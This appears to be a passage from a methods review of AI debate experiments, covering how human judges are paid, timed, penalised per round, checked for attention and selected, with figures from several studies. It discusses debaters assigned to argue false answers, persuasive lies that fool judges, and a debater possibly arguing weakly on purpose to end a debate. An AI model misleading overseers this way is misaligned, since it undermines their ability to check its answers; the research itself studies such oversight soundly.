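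When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 9 of the 16 who replied said that longer arguments were easier to judge, and 6 said that length made no difference. Longer arguments can explain more of a story that the judge can't see. But an argument that is easier to follow may also be easier to believe, even if it's wrong.

There is some evidence that judges favour longer arguments. Parrish and colleagues found that ten extra words made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer, and each extra quotation added 4.2 points. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, making one side wordier moved verdicts about 11 points towards it, but this result was not statistically significant on its own. The wordier side also received an extra supporting reason, so length may not have been the only cause.

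A maximum length reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, since Parrish and colleagues found the effect among arguments that all met the 500-character limit. A minimum length also helps, because it stops one debater from writing three times as much as the other.

Comparisons between debate and consultancy raise a similar problem, because two debaters with 150 words each produce twice as much text as one consultant with the same limit. Michael et al. and Khan et al. therefore gave consultants twice the allowance of a single debater. Khan et al. introduced this rule partway through their trials to check that debate wasn't winning just because its transcripts were longer, and found that judges were still more accurate with debate.

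A cap that is too tight could keep the decisive passage out of the debate. This happened at least briefly in one debate run by Michael and colleagues, when the judge asked for a passage and the debater replied that it exceeded the quotation limit. On average, though, their human debaters used only 72% of the quotation allowance and 88% of the total allowance.

The debaters' poor choice of quotations seems to have been a bigger problem than lack of space. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater had chosen quotations badly in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong. The AI debaters often repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of using the space for new ones.

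### Setting a time limit

The 90-second limit in the single-turn experiment was also meant to keep judges from becoming experts. Judges could see the whole story, and without the limit they could have read it in 21 minutes and ignored the debaters. Michael and colleagues hid the story instead, so they could let judges spend as long as they liked on the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues tested different time limits on a separate group of judges while the writers were still producing arguments. They began with 60 seconds. Several judges said this wasn't enough to read the arguments, so in the second round the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half the questions. In the third round they allowed 90 seconds for half and 120 for the rest.

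Changing the time limit made almost no difference to judges' accuracy, which rose very slightly between 60 and 90 seconds and, if anything, fell a little between 90 and 120. Extra time helped most when judges had only the story, without quotations or arguments. Parrish and colleagues concluded that lack of reading time was probably not the main reason the arguments had failed to help, though they accepted that even 120 seconds might have been too short.

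These pilots varied the time judges were allowed rather than the time they used. If only a quarter of judges used an extra 30 seconds, and it made them eight points more accurate, overall accuracy would rise by two points, which a small pilot could easily miss. In the main experiment, most judges finished well before the 90-second limit, so a longer limit could have helped only a minority.

Extra effort may improve accuracy even though judges' average time and accuracy are uncorrelated, because people read at different speeds. Two judges might both read all 225 words of a pair of arguments and both be right 75% of the time, though one takes 45 seconds and the other takes 90. Time and accuracy are unrelated across these two judges, but if the experimenter stopped the slower one after 45 seconds, that judge would miss half of the text and probably make more mistakes.

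Because of the time limit, nobody in this experiment could spend five minutes on a question, so the correlation also can't show what five minutes would have achieved. To find out whether effort helps, an experimenter has to vary how long the same kinds of people spend, for example by randomly assigning them different limits or bonuses. The pilots came closer to doing this, so they are better evidence than the correlation that another half-minute helped little on this task.

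In their two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues based the limit on how long people actually needed. Their pilot judges first read the arguments with no time limit and without the story. They then read the counter-arguments, and finally got access to the story for up to five minutes. The researchers used the times of the 16 most accurate judges, whom they kept for the main experiment:

| Stage of the pilot | A quarter took less than | Median | A quarter took more than |
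|---|---|---|---|
| First arguments | 49 seconds | 73 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Counter-arguments | 35 seconds | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Story | 54 seconds | 117 seconds | 195 seconds |

For the main experiment, judges needed time to read the arguments and look through the story. Parrish and colleagues added the upper-quartile times for those two stages, 101 and 195 seconds, and rounded the total of 296 seconds up to a five-minute limit. Even if the same readings had been slow at both stages, only about a quarter should have exceeded the limit. The share was probably smaller, because a question with long arguments doesn't always need a long search.

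This is a sensible method to copy, but the resulting five minutes may not suit other judges, because the times came from selected freelancers. A group of slower readers would need its own pilot.

A long time limit also makes judges who can see the source text less dependent on the debaters. An average reader could read about 1,200 words in five minutes, nearly a quarter of a typical story, compared with about 360 words in 90 seconds. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges may have learned as much from even 90 seconds of skimming as from the short arguments, which would help explain why those judges gave the arguments little attention.

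A time limit saves money when experimenters pay judges by the hour. At $35 an hour, a five-minute maximum caps pay at $2.92 per verdict, though it may also cut judges off when a confusing debate needs more thought. Judges who earn a fixed fee per task already have a reason to finish quickly, so a maximum mainly preserves the gap in knowledge between them and the debaters. Some experimenters also set a minimum reading time to stop judges from rushing.

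### Charging for each extra round

Michael and colleagues let judges decide when they had heard enough. After each round, the judge entered a probability for each answer, and then either ended the session or asked for another round. The final score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm rewards honest probabilities, for the reason given in the last section, and the second term is the turn penalty. A judge who is certain and right scores zero before the penalty, and one who reports 50% scores −1. These points are also called bits, so going from 50% to certainty in the right answer is a gain of one bit.

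Judges were paid by the hour, and their score affected only their place on the leaderboard. Asking for an extra round lowered a judge's score but, if anything, gave them more paid work.

Michael and colleagues added the penalty because an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole story. The two debaters could together quote up to 1.8% of an average story per round, so quoting all of it would take about 55 rounds, and the penalty would by then be nearly 2.8 points. A judge who starts at 50% can gain at most one point by becoming certain, and the penalty would cancel that gain after 20 rounds.

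The penalty didn't apply to debaters. If it had, a debater who expected to lose might have made a weak argument on purpose to end the debate sooner.

To decide whether another round is worthwhile, the judge has to compare the penalty with what the round might reveal. Suppose a judge is 90% sure. An honest judge at that level expects to score

0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = −0.469

by stopping now, ignoring any penalties already incurred. Suppose another round would leave the judge 97.5% sure four times in five, and only 60% sure otherwise. The expected score is −0.169 at 97.5% and −0.971 at 60%. Weighted by how likely they are, these average −0.329. The round therefore gains about 0.14 bits and costs 0.05, so the judge should ask for it.

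The judge's confidence stays at 90% on average, because it has a four in five chance of rising to 97.5% and a one in five chance of falling to 60%. The benefit comes from learning which of these two kinds of case the judge is facing.

A less informative round isn't worth the penalty. If it were equally likely to move the same judge to 95% or 85%, the gain would be only 0.02 bits.

Michael and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.05 because they calculated that a judge at 90% would benefit from another round even if it raised the judge's confidence by only two points. This makes the penalty look milder than it is, because a judge who knew that the next round would raise confidence to 92% should already report 92%. An honest judge can expect the round to move confidence either up or down, and a two-point move either way adds only about 0.003 bits to the expected score. To make up for the penalty,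 the round must be able to move a judge at 90% by about 7.5 points in either direction, or a judge at 50% by about 13.

The scoring rule gave judges a stronger reason to stop than its designers seem to have intended. Some judges may have stopped early just because of the penalty.

One published debate shows how much an extra round can help. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening speeches, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer and complained that the honest debater's evidence didn't mention the arms, even though the debater had quoted a line about a cache of small arms.

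The debater objected, and the judge admitted the mistake and moved to 60% on the correct answer. After another round, the judge ended the debate at 99%. The logarithmic term of the score would have been −1.74 if the judge had stopped after the openings, but was −0.01 for the final report. The two extra rounds therefore gained about 1.7 points, against a penalty of 0.1. Michael and colleagues picked this transcript by hand as an interesting case, so few rounds are likely to be as valuable. But it shows that another round can correct an inattentive judge by giving a misread debater the chance to object.

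### Judges who stopped too early

Judges often stopped too soon. Michael and colleagues found that 25% of the human debates that judges got wrong had ended after a single round. In another 8%, the judge had changed sides and ended the debate before either debater could respond to the new reasoning. For consultancies that judges got wrong, the figures were 8% and 4%.

These percentages are based on only about 24 mistakes in 154 human debates, so the 25% is about six debates and the 8% about two. It's also hard to know how harmful early stopping was without knowing how many correct verdicts came after one round. If judges had ended a quarter of all debates after one round, those debates would have been no more likely than the rest to end in a mistake. But the average debate lasted 2.7 rounds, so probably less than a quarter ended that early.

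Judges who stop after the opening speeches are still a concern. The debaters wrote those speeches simultaneously, without seeing each other's arguments, so these judges have read no rebuttals. Debaters who expect judges to stop there can also lie more safely. Even in debates that end early, the possibility of another round forces debaters to prepare for an opponent who might expose them.

Judges also sometimes failed to use what they had already read. In about nine debates, or 38% of those with mistaken verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. This inattention was the most common judge error. Some of these debates may also be among those that ended early, since Michael and colleagues could assign several causes to the same mistake.

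They suspect that judges stopped early because another round took time and effort, a cost that the scoring rule ignored. Suppose a judge would rather give up 50 cents than read and respond to another round, and values each leaderboard point at *v* dollars. In the earlier example, the round is worth 0.09 points after the penalty. The judge continues only if

0.09 × *v* > 0.50,

which means a point has to be worth more than about $5.60. Removing the penalty altogether would lower that figure only to about $3.60. For a judge who doesn't much care about the leaderboard, neither version is enough.

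The scheduling may have made another round more tiresome. The researchers set aside times each week for the debaters to work, but participants could otherwise take their turns whenever they liked. In the debate about Pashkov, the judge blamed the misreading on their state of mind the week before. A judge who returns to a debate after several days has to reread it or rely on memory, and may prefer to end it.

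### Judges who went on too long

The scores suggest that judges made the opposite mistake as well, in the sessions where they were learning little:

| Condition | Average rounds | Accuracy | Information gained per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 2.7 | 84% | 0.09 bits | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 4.0 | 74% | 0.01 bits | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 3.8 | 78% | 0.00 bits | −1.20 |
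| AI consultancy | 4.2 | 80% | 0.01 bits | −1.16 |

A judge who reports 50% at the outset and leaves scores −1. In three of the four conditions, Michael and colleagues found, the average judge did worse than that. Only in debates between humans did a round provide more information than the 0.05 it cost. (The AI speaker was GPT-4, which is long superseded, so its low scores are not evidence about current systems.)

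Judges who were right 74% to 80% of the time scored worse than someone who knew nothing, partly because of the penalty, which took away 0.2 points over about four rounds. Overconfidence probably also lowered their scores. A judge who is right 74% of the time but always reports 95% averages −1.18 before any penalty, because each confident mistake loses more than four points. The same judge would average −0.83 by always reporting 74%.

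These judges would have scored better by ending unproductive sessions earlier and reporting low confidence. The advice from the group's feedback sessions included this, for judges who weren't getting much information from an AI. It must be hard to follow, because a judge who has spent three rounds trying to get a useful quotation from a consultant may feel that the next question will succeed, and that reporting 55% after all that work would be a failure.

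The number of rounds can also be a misleading measure of how much judges read. Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the difference in rounds. But the two debaters together wrote about 1,319 characters a round, compared with 1,004 for a consultant. Multiplying by the average number of rounds gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy, so consultancies were only about 11% longer. Consultancy judges were less accurate despite reading slightly more, so the advantage of debate didn't come from extra text.

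### Compulsory rounds and larger rewards

Michael and colleagues propose two remedies for early stopping. Experimenters could require judges to wait for at least one more round after the first, and again whenever they change sides, or they could increase the reward for being right.

The compulsory round is cheap when AI systems are debating, because two 750-character speeches take about a minute to read, which costs around 60 cents at $35 an hour. With human debaters, writing the extra speeches would be most of the expense. If the rule had corrected all eight debates in which judges stopped after one round or straight after changing sides, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 89%. This is an upper limit, because some of those judges would still have been wrong after hearing more, and a judge who wanted to leave might only skim the extra round.

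A larger reward addresses the judge's motivation more directly, but it has to be large compared with the effort of another round. Multiplying both the score and the penalty by ten would not change what a judge gives up to gain a point, so judges would stop at the same moment if the leaderboard mattered no more to them than before. Paying judges real money for better scores would make a difference, and a smaller penalty might too. A larger reward could also make judges prolong sessions that were getting nowhere, so it would not help with the other mistake.

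Later experimenters have mostly not let judges choose when to end a debate. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, partly to avoid the early stopping that Michael and colleagues had seen. They considered three the minimum for a real exchange, since debaters can criticise each other in the second round and defend themselves in the third. Carro and colleagues also used three rounds.

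Judges seem to find three rounds about right or slightly short. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, no judge reported usually deciding after the first round, and 7 of the 16 said more than three rounds would be useful. A fourth round at the maximum length would add 300 words, which would cost about 74 cents in reading time.

Evidence on whether further rounds improve accuracy is less encouraging. When Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments to the written arguments, judges' second judgements were not significantly more accurate than their first on the questions they answered. But those judges could also search the story, so they needed the debaters less.

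AI judges have also gained little from extra rounds. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate, and that weaker ones became less accurate as debates went on. Those models are now obsolete, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern with newer ones. Four AI judges each gave the same verdict on about 94% to 99% of questions whether they saw the full debate or only the opening speeches.

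Human judges may still need the rebuttals, even if those AI judges can skip them. One of the AI judges, working on programming problems, checked the answer for itself in at least 94% of its correct verdicts. A judge who can do that doesn't need a debater to point out every error. People judging a debate about a story they can't see can check only the quotations, so the other debater's reply may be their only sign that a quotation is misleading.

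Fixed rounds make experiments easier to run and compare, but judges waste attention on questions that the opening speeches have already settled. Experimenters also can't learn from them how judges would ration their own time, as an overseer with thousands of decisions to check would have to. A reasonable compromise is to require two rounds, let judges ask for more up to a maximum of perhaps five, and have them enter a probability after each round. The experimenter can then calculate how accurate the verdicts would have been if the debate had stopped earlier, and use the results to set the number of rounds for the next study.

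## Paying judges when nobody knows the right answer

Accuracy bonuses, tiers and scoring rules all need an answer key, and overseers would not have one if they used debate as its inventors intended. They could still hide a few questions with known answers among the rest, have experts check a sample of verdicts later, or pay judges based on how their verdicts relate to those of other judges.

### Hidden questions and later audits

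An experimenter who knows the answer to one question in ten can pay an accuracy bonus only on those questions. If judges can't tell which ones they are, a $4 bonus on each rewards careful reading as much, on average, as a 40-cent bonus on every question. But judges then spend a tenth of their time on debates whose answers the experimenter already knows. At the $5.40 per judgement that Khan and colleagues paid, this adds 60 cents to the cost of each useful verdict.

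The hidden questions may be hard to disguise. Questions with known answers are likely to be easier, since somebody has already answered them, and judges who notice this can save their effort for the questions that determine their pay. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, raise a similar worry about online courses in which students grade each other's work. Students may grade carefully while the course tests them on assignments that staff have already graded, and then stop trying.

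With a later audit, judges can't tell which questions will determine their bonus, because the experimenter picks them after the verdicts are in. Checking a QuALITY verdict means reading the story, which costs about $12.25 at $35 an hour, so auditing 5% of verdicts adds an average of about 61 cents per verdict. To match a 40-cent bonus on every verdict, each correct audited verdict has to earn $8. Pay then depends heavily on luck. A judge who gives 47 verdicts has a 9% chance that none is audited.

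Dasgupta and Ghosh consider both methods wasteful on the scale needed to motivate people. They had in mind huge numbers of small tasks, such as labelling images, of which experts can check only a tiny fraction. In a debate experiment with a few hundred questions, experts can check a larger share, provided they can find the answers at all. If they can't, the only evidence about a verdict is what other judges said.

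### Paying judges who agree

The simplest scheme pays two judges whenever they give the same answer. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of questions. A judge who guesses agrees with a careful partner only half the time, so judges earn more by reading the debate. A similar scheme produced the most accurate work among the fourteen that Shaw, Horton and Chen compared.

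But two judges who always answer "A" agree every time without reading anything. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) describes another problem, which it calls a beauty contest. A judge who expects most people to disagree with them has a reason to give the popular answer instead of their own.

Dasgupta and Ghosh deal with the judges who always answer "A" by subtracting the agreement that would have happened anyway. This is a form of peer prediction, the general name for paying people according to how their answers relate to other people's. In its simplest version, the scheme has four steps:

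1. Give two judges one question in common, and give each of them another question that the other doesn't get.
2. Add one point if they agree on the shared question.
3. Compare their answers to the two unrelated questions, and subtract one point if both said "A" or both said "B".
4. Repeat this for every question a judge answers, and pay a fixed sum per point.

With more unrelated questions, the experimenter can subtract an average instead. If one judge answered "A" on a share *x* of these questions and the other on a share *y*, the deduction is *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*).

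The table shows the average score per question when "A" and "B" are each right half the time.

| What the two judges do | Agree on the shared question | Agree on unrelated questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully and are right 80% of the time | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| One reads carefully and the other guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always answer "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both pick whichever answer is longer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

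The last row shows a loophole. The deduction penalises judges who favour a label, but it misses those who favour the longer answer, because that answer is sometimes "A" and sometimes "B". Two judges who go by length therefore earn almost three times as much as two who read. The proofs by Dasgupta and Ghosh don't cover this case because they assume that a judge who makes no effort learns nothing. An experimenter can close the loophole by recording the longer answer as "A" on every question, whatever order the judges see, but this requires guessing in advance which shortcut the judges will use.

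For a judge who is right with probability *p* and has a partner who is right with probability *q*, the average score is

(*p* − ½) × (2*q* − 1).

An accuracy bonus rewards the judge in proportion to *p* − ½ alone, but the incentive here also depends on how often the partner is right. To match a 40-cent accuracy bonus, each point must pay 67 cents if partners are right 80% of the time, and $2 if they are right 60% of the time. The scheme therefore costs most on hard questions, where it would be most useful.

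The scheme also relies on several assumptions. Judges who try must be right more often than not, and their mistakes must be unrelated. They must not know who their partner is, or they could collude. The questions must look equally hard at the start, because judges who can spot the difficult ones have a reason to put less effort into them.

Under these conditions, Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else reads carefully and reports honestly, each judge does best by doing the same. No other stable arrangement pays the judges more. But if everyone else guesses, careful reading earns a judge nothing, so everyone guessing is also stable.

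A few judges who always read carefully are enough to give the others a reason to read instead of guess, even if the experimenter doesn't know who the careful judges are. But the payment per point may have to be very high. If only 5% of possible partners are reliable, reading raises a judge's average score by just 0.009 points. With a 40-cent accuracy bonus, the same reading earns a judge an average of 12 cents more. To match that, the scheme would have to pay more than $13 per point.

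### Turning scores into wages

Scores can be negative, which would leave some judges owing money. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest avoiding this by adding one point to every score. At 67 cents a point, a judge who guesses earns an average of 67 cents per verdict, and one who reads carefully earns 79. The accuracy bonus gives the same 12-cent reward for reading but pays the guesser only 20 cents and the careful judge 32.

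*High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) studies how to pay people when nobody knows the right answer and they can choose how hard to work. Suppose full effort costs a worker $10 and earns an average score of 10, while 90% effort costs $9 and earns 9.9. To make the last tenth of effort worth its $1 cost, the payment has to be $10 per point, so the worker receives an average of $100 for effort that cost them $10. Deducting a fixed sum from everyone would lower the average payment, but workers who scored low through bad luck would then owe money.

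Their solution is to pay by rank, for example with prizes for the highest scores. This costs least when scores respond strongly to effort and contain little noise. Scores based on a single partner are very noisy. Over 47 verdicts, a judge who guesses would outscore a judge with 80% accuracy about one time in ten, even if both had careful partners. With an answer key, this would happen about one time in a thousand. Comparing each judge with many others would reduce the noise.

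Prizes can also encourage people to gamble, because an erratic strategy that lowers their average score may improve their chance of coming first. Zhang and Schoenebeck show that adding random noise to everyone's score can remove this temptation, though it also raises the payment needed to motivate effort. They tested their scheme in simulations based on real labelling data, so it is unclear how paid people would respond. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that rewarding effort may disadvantage people with little time or little experience of the task, and a prize for the top few could make this worse.

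### When a false argument fools both judges

In debate, judges' mistakes are likely to be related, because one debater is trying to cause them. Suppose a false argument fools every careful judge in 20% of debates and none in the rest. Judges are still right 80% of the time, but they now always agree, so they earn as much for a shared mistake as for a correct verdict, and their average score rises from 0.18 to 0.50.

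Judges still have a reason to read, since guessing earns nothing, but they have less reason to check a convincing argument carefully. If a false argument persuades 90% of careful readers, a judge who accepts it expects to score 0.40, while one who rejects it expects to lose 0.40. At 67 cents a point, that is an expected gain or loss of 27 cents. A judge who recognises that the argument is false, but realises that most others will believe it, can therefore expect to earn more by pretending to believe it too.

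Giving the two judges different transcripts may help. Khan and colleagues had their AI debaters produce a new transcript for each judge, even when two judges had the same question under the same procedure. Suppose half of the mistakes in the example come from the story itself and would happen with any transcript, while the rest depend on what the debaters happened to write. With separate transcripts, the judges would agree on 82% of questions instead of all of them, and their average score would fall from 0.50 to 0.32, closer to the 0.18 they would earn if their mistakes were unrelated.

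The honest debater has another chance to find the decisive quotation in a new transcript. But an AI system that overlooked it once may well overlook it again, and the story's most tempting misleading quotation is available in every debate. Using different AI systems as debaters might vary the arguments more.

The problem is easier to solve in consultancy. An experimenter can give one judge a consultant who argues for "A" and the other a consultant who argues for "B". Two judges who believe whatever they hear will then always disagree. This isn't possible in debate, where each judge hears both sides.

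Another possibility is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each judge gives a verdict and also predicts how others will vote, and the experimenter rewards answers that are more common than the judges predicted. Suppose 30% of judges see through a false argument but expect the other 70% to believe it, while those who believe it expect only 5% to disagree. On average, the judges predict that 12.5% will choose the right answer. Since 30% actually choose it, those judges earn the reward even though they are in the minority.

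This works only if the judges who spot the lie know that few others will. As Dasgupta and Ghosh point out, the truth serum also needs many people to answer each question. With 50 judges at $5.40 each, a single question would cost $270.

### Experiments with people

The first controlled online test of peer prediction went badly. In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), groups of three or four Mechanical Turk workers played a game in which each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet and reported which it was. Their pay depended on how their reports compared. In one version, players earned $1.50 a round if everyone claimed to have M&M's, but an average of 91 cents if everyone was honest. The share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while only about 5% of games ended with everyone honest.

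In another version, Gao and colleagues cut the pay for identical reports to 15 cents, well below the 50 cents players could expect if everyone was honest. Players mostly stopped coordinating, but no game settled on honesty. When workers played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, two thirds were honest throughout.

A debate experiment could avoid some of what went wrong here. The players faced the same partners for at least 20 rounds and saw a summary of their reports after each one, which made coordination easy. Debate researchers could hide other judges' verdicts and change partners often. The experiment also used older payment rules, without the deduction that Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced. And the players already knew which sweet they had, so the experiment couldn't show whether peer prediction makes people work harder to find an answer.

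Baillon and colleagues tested effort directly, with data from 210 American students on Prolific. Participants saw two boxes of yellow and blue balls and had to say which one the computer had secretly chosen. Before answering, they could do a tedious counting task to see one ball from the chosen box. One group received a flat fee, another gained 20p for each right answer and lost 20p for each wrong one, and a third bet on how other participants would answer. For example, if the expected share for a box was 60% and 82% of the others picked it, people who had picked it won 22p.

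Betting on other people's answers made participants 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting than a flat fee did. Paying for accuracy made them 23 points more likely, so betting had nearly two thirds of that effect without using the right answers.

This is the most encouraging result for debate, but each participant saw a separately drawn ball, so the experiment's design ruled out the shared mistakes that a persuasive debater can cause. Counting is also simpler than following an argument. In a debate where "A" and "B" are equally likely to be right, each should get 50% of the judges' answers on average. The scheme would take the share of other judges who agreed with a judge, subtract 50%, and pay the judge that fraction of the stake, or charge it if the result was negative. With £1 stakes and judges who are right 80% of the time, the average win would be 18p, the same as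 under the scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh.

The rule needs adjusting for small groups. Baillon and colleagues cancel all bets if everyone gives the same answer, to stop people from profiting by coordinating. Five judges who are each right 80% of the time would all agree on about a third of questions, even without coordinating, and would earn nothing for them.

In a second study, UK students reported whether they had been in situations that broke Covid-19 guidance, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. Those who bet on other people's answers admitted to about 8 to 10 percentage points more of these situations than those paid a flat fee. Nobody could check the answers, but people were more likely to hide breaches than invent them, so the extra admissions were probably true. The effect appeared when students were asked whether a situation had happened at least once in the past week,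 but apparently not when they were asked whether it had happened at least twice.

In a field experiment reported in *Paying for the Truth*, Roth and Rigol (2016) found that respondents could expect to earn the most by answering honestly under one version of the truth serum. This supports the formula, but Lehmann (2024) reviewed mechanisms of this kind and concludes that most are too complicated to explain to participants, which also makes them hard to test. The betting rule is much easier to explain.

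Some researchers use these payments without testing them. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) describes a study that gave $5 to the 10% of participants with the best truth-serum scores, and another $5 to the 10% who wrote the most detailed and persuasive reasons. The study did not compare these bonuses with a flat fee. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to AI models instead of paid people. Nobody seems to have tried peer prediction on debate judges.

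### Choosing judges by agreement

In the filtering week, Khan and colleagues measured how often each of the 30 recruits agreed with the consensus on 24 hard questions. They also rated the quality of each recruit's written explanations. They dropped the quarter who agreed least often and anyone whose explanations they rated low, which left 21 judges.

A quarter of 30 is seven or eight people, so the explanations can have removed only one or two who had met the agreement standard. When the researchers later checked the verdicts against the answer key, agreement and accuracy ranked the judges in much the same order.

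Two features of the design made agreement with the consensus a better test. Half of the questions used consultancy, and the software chose at random which answer each judge's consultant would defend, so judges who simply believed their consultants would have agreed with the consensus only about half the time. The researchers had also picked questions that everyone who read the full story had answered correctly and considered unambiguous.

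Agreement may be a poor guide on harder questions. If the majority is right with probability *m*, and a judge's mistakes are unrelated to the majority's, a judge with accuracy *p* agrees with the majority with probability *mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*). The table compares two judges:

| How often the majority is right | Agreement for a judge who is right 90% of the time | Agreement for a judge who is right 70% of the time |
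|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 68% |
| 60% | 58% | 54% |
| 40% | 42% | 46% |

When the majority is nearly always right, the better judge agrees with it on about four more questions out of 24 than the worse judge does. When the majority is right 60% of the time, the gap shrinks to about one question, too small to separate the two judges reliably. If persuasive lies fool most people on most questions, the experimenter will tend to keep the worse judge.

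Written explanations offer only limited protection, because a judge who believes a false argument can write a perfectly good explanation by repeating it.

Before relying on agreement between judges for harder questions, an experimenter could have experts determine the correct answers to a small sample of questions, ranging from easy to hard. If the judges who agree most with the others stop being the most accurate as the questions get harder, agreement is no longer a safe basis for choosing or paying judges.

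## Checking that judges read and excluding those who do not

Payment gives judges a reason to read, but experimenters still have to check whether they did. Most debate experimenters test their judges or slow them down, and exclude those who fail. Liu and colleagues used nearly every available method in their detective debates, so their procedure is a good guide to what a judge goes through.

### Before the debate

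After reading the instructions, participants in Liu and colleagues' study had to pick the correct description of their task, which was to choose the side accusing the actual culprit. Anyone who chose wrongly could reread the instructions and try once more, and those who failed twice left without pay. The rest judged a practice debate of four short speeches. The researchers then told them the right answer and explained how to compare the two sides' evidence.

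These steps reduce misunderstanding, but some judges remained confused. Of the 242 who later explained their verdicts in writing, 13 discussed only how well each side argued, and 46 looked for clues that weren't in the story.

A test at this stage can also measure reading ability. Parrish and colleagues had applicants read five passages of 105 to 184 words and answer two questions about each, and accepted only those who got at least 90% right. If the experimenter rejects applicants before assigning them to debate or consultancy, the test can't make the two groups differ.

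### Making judges wait

A reading gate stops a judge from moving on before a minimum time has passed. In the detective debates, judges had to open the speeches in order. Opening a speech started a countdown based on a reading speed of 600 words a minute, and judges could open the next speech only after the countdown ended and they had marked the current one as read. The countdowns totaled 61 to 83 seconds, depending on the debate. An average reader would need about two and a half to three and a half minutes for the same text, so judges could still skim.

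He and colleagues made participants wait much longer in their study of AI answers about unseen images. Participants could respond only after the time an average adult would take to read the AI's explanation, at 238 words a minute, plus ten seconds. For a 100-word text, the wait is 35 seconds, compared with 10 under the faster rule.

The slower gate isn't clearly better. Someone who reads 350 words a minute would finish those 100 words in 17 seconds and have 18 seconds left for another browser tab. The slower gate also makes skimmers harder to spot, because everyone's recorded time is at least as long as an average reader's. With the faster gate, the experimenter can see from the data when a judge has clicked as soon as each countdown ended and so gone through the debate at nearly 600 words a minute. Liu and colleagues mention this as a reason for their design.

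Neither group compared a gate with no gate, so it isn't known whether forced waiting makes judges more accurate or only slower.

### Attention checks among the ordinary tasks

When judges do many tasks, the experimenter can hide attention checks among them. In the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, about 10% of the tasks were attention checks. The researchers took an argument or some quotations from a different question about the same story and attached them to the wrong answer. A judge who looked at both sides should have noticed that one was about something else. The researchers barred workers whose accuracy on the checks was below 60% after at least five checks in one version of the task. They barred 6.2% of workers, and the median accuracy on the checks was 88.9%.

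Each check has two possible answers, so judges who guess get half of the checks right on average. The table shows how likely different judges are to be barred after exactly five checks, assuming that a judge who always reads scores 88.9%.

| Judge | Expected accuracy on checks | Chance of being barred after five |
|---|---|---|
| Always reads | 89% | 1% |
| Reads 60% of the time and otherwise guesses | 73% | 12% |
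| Always guesses | 50% | 50% |

The rule protects honest workers but is slow to remove the others. Because the researchers kept monitoring, a judge who always guessed would have had about an 81% chance of being barred by the tenth check. But with one check in every ten tasks, the tenth check comes after about 100 tasks, and by then the researchers may already have used most of the guesser's verdicts.

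A score of 88.9% is also consistent with guessing on 22% of tasks, if a judge who reads never misses a check. The true rate of guessing is probably lower, since some people must have made honest mistakes with only 90 seconds per task.

Such an easy check can identify only people who don't look at the material at all. A judge who skims can notice from the first sentence that an argument is about the wrong topic, then go back to picking whichever side sounds more confident. Where the quotations were also mismatched, judges could pass without reading the written arguments, and some later admitted to skipping the arguments on the ordinary tasks.

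If a harder check requires judges to weigh two plausible arguments, some attentive judges will fail because they find debates difficult. Excluding them raises the measured accuracy of debate by removing people it didn't help. Attention checks probably have to be easy, so they can set only a low standard.

The checks should also be equally easy under every procedure. Parrish and colleagues had no arguments to mismatch when judges saw only the story, so they instead used questions that people could answer by skimming or searching the text. A worker who was bad at searching might fail those checks and lose access, even if they would have passed the checks used in the other procedures.

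Zhu and colleagues used a single check in their study of AI answers to maths problems. Among the 16 ordinary answers, each student saw one solution to a simpler problem that contained an obvious error, and passed by marking it as incorrect. All 19 students passed, but this is limited evidence that they were all reading, because a student who guessed had an even chance of passing. If 29% of students had guessed, all 19 would still have passed about one time in twenty.

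The students had already passed a harder entry test, which required finding the step where an AI's solution went wrong. An obvious error would therefore have tested whether they were paying attention at that moment, but revealed little about their ability.

### After the verdict

Someone who judges only one debate can't do a series of checks, so Liu and colleagues asked each participant afterwards what had happened in the story. For one debate, the right answer was that a valuable necklace went missing, and the wrong options included a cancelled meeting and a written confession. Only two of the 400 participants failed this check.

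The opening speeches described the incident, so a judge who read only those could answer the question. To find out whether judges reached the rebuttals, an experimenter would have to ask about something first mentioned there. The question should still be about a plain fact, because otherwise it would also test memory or understanding.

The researchers also excluded 29 people for reading faster than 400 words a minute, the top of the normal range for silent reading. In the shortest debate, that meant spending less than about 92 seconds on the speeches. The gate alone took 61 seconds, so a skimmer could avoid exclusion by staying about 30 seconds longer.

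This left 369 judges who had understood the task, waited through every speech, taken a plausible time and known what the story was about. Their verdicts still moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the manipulative rewriting (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Passing the checks did not protect judges from persuasion. This is not surprising, because none of the checks tested whether a judge could tell a good argument from a bad one.

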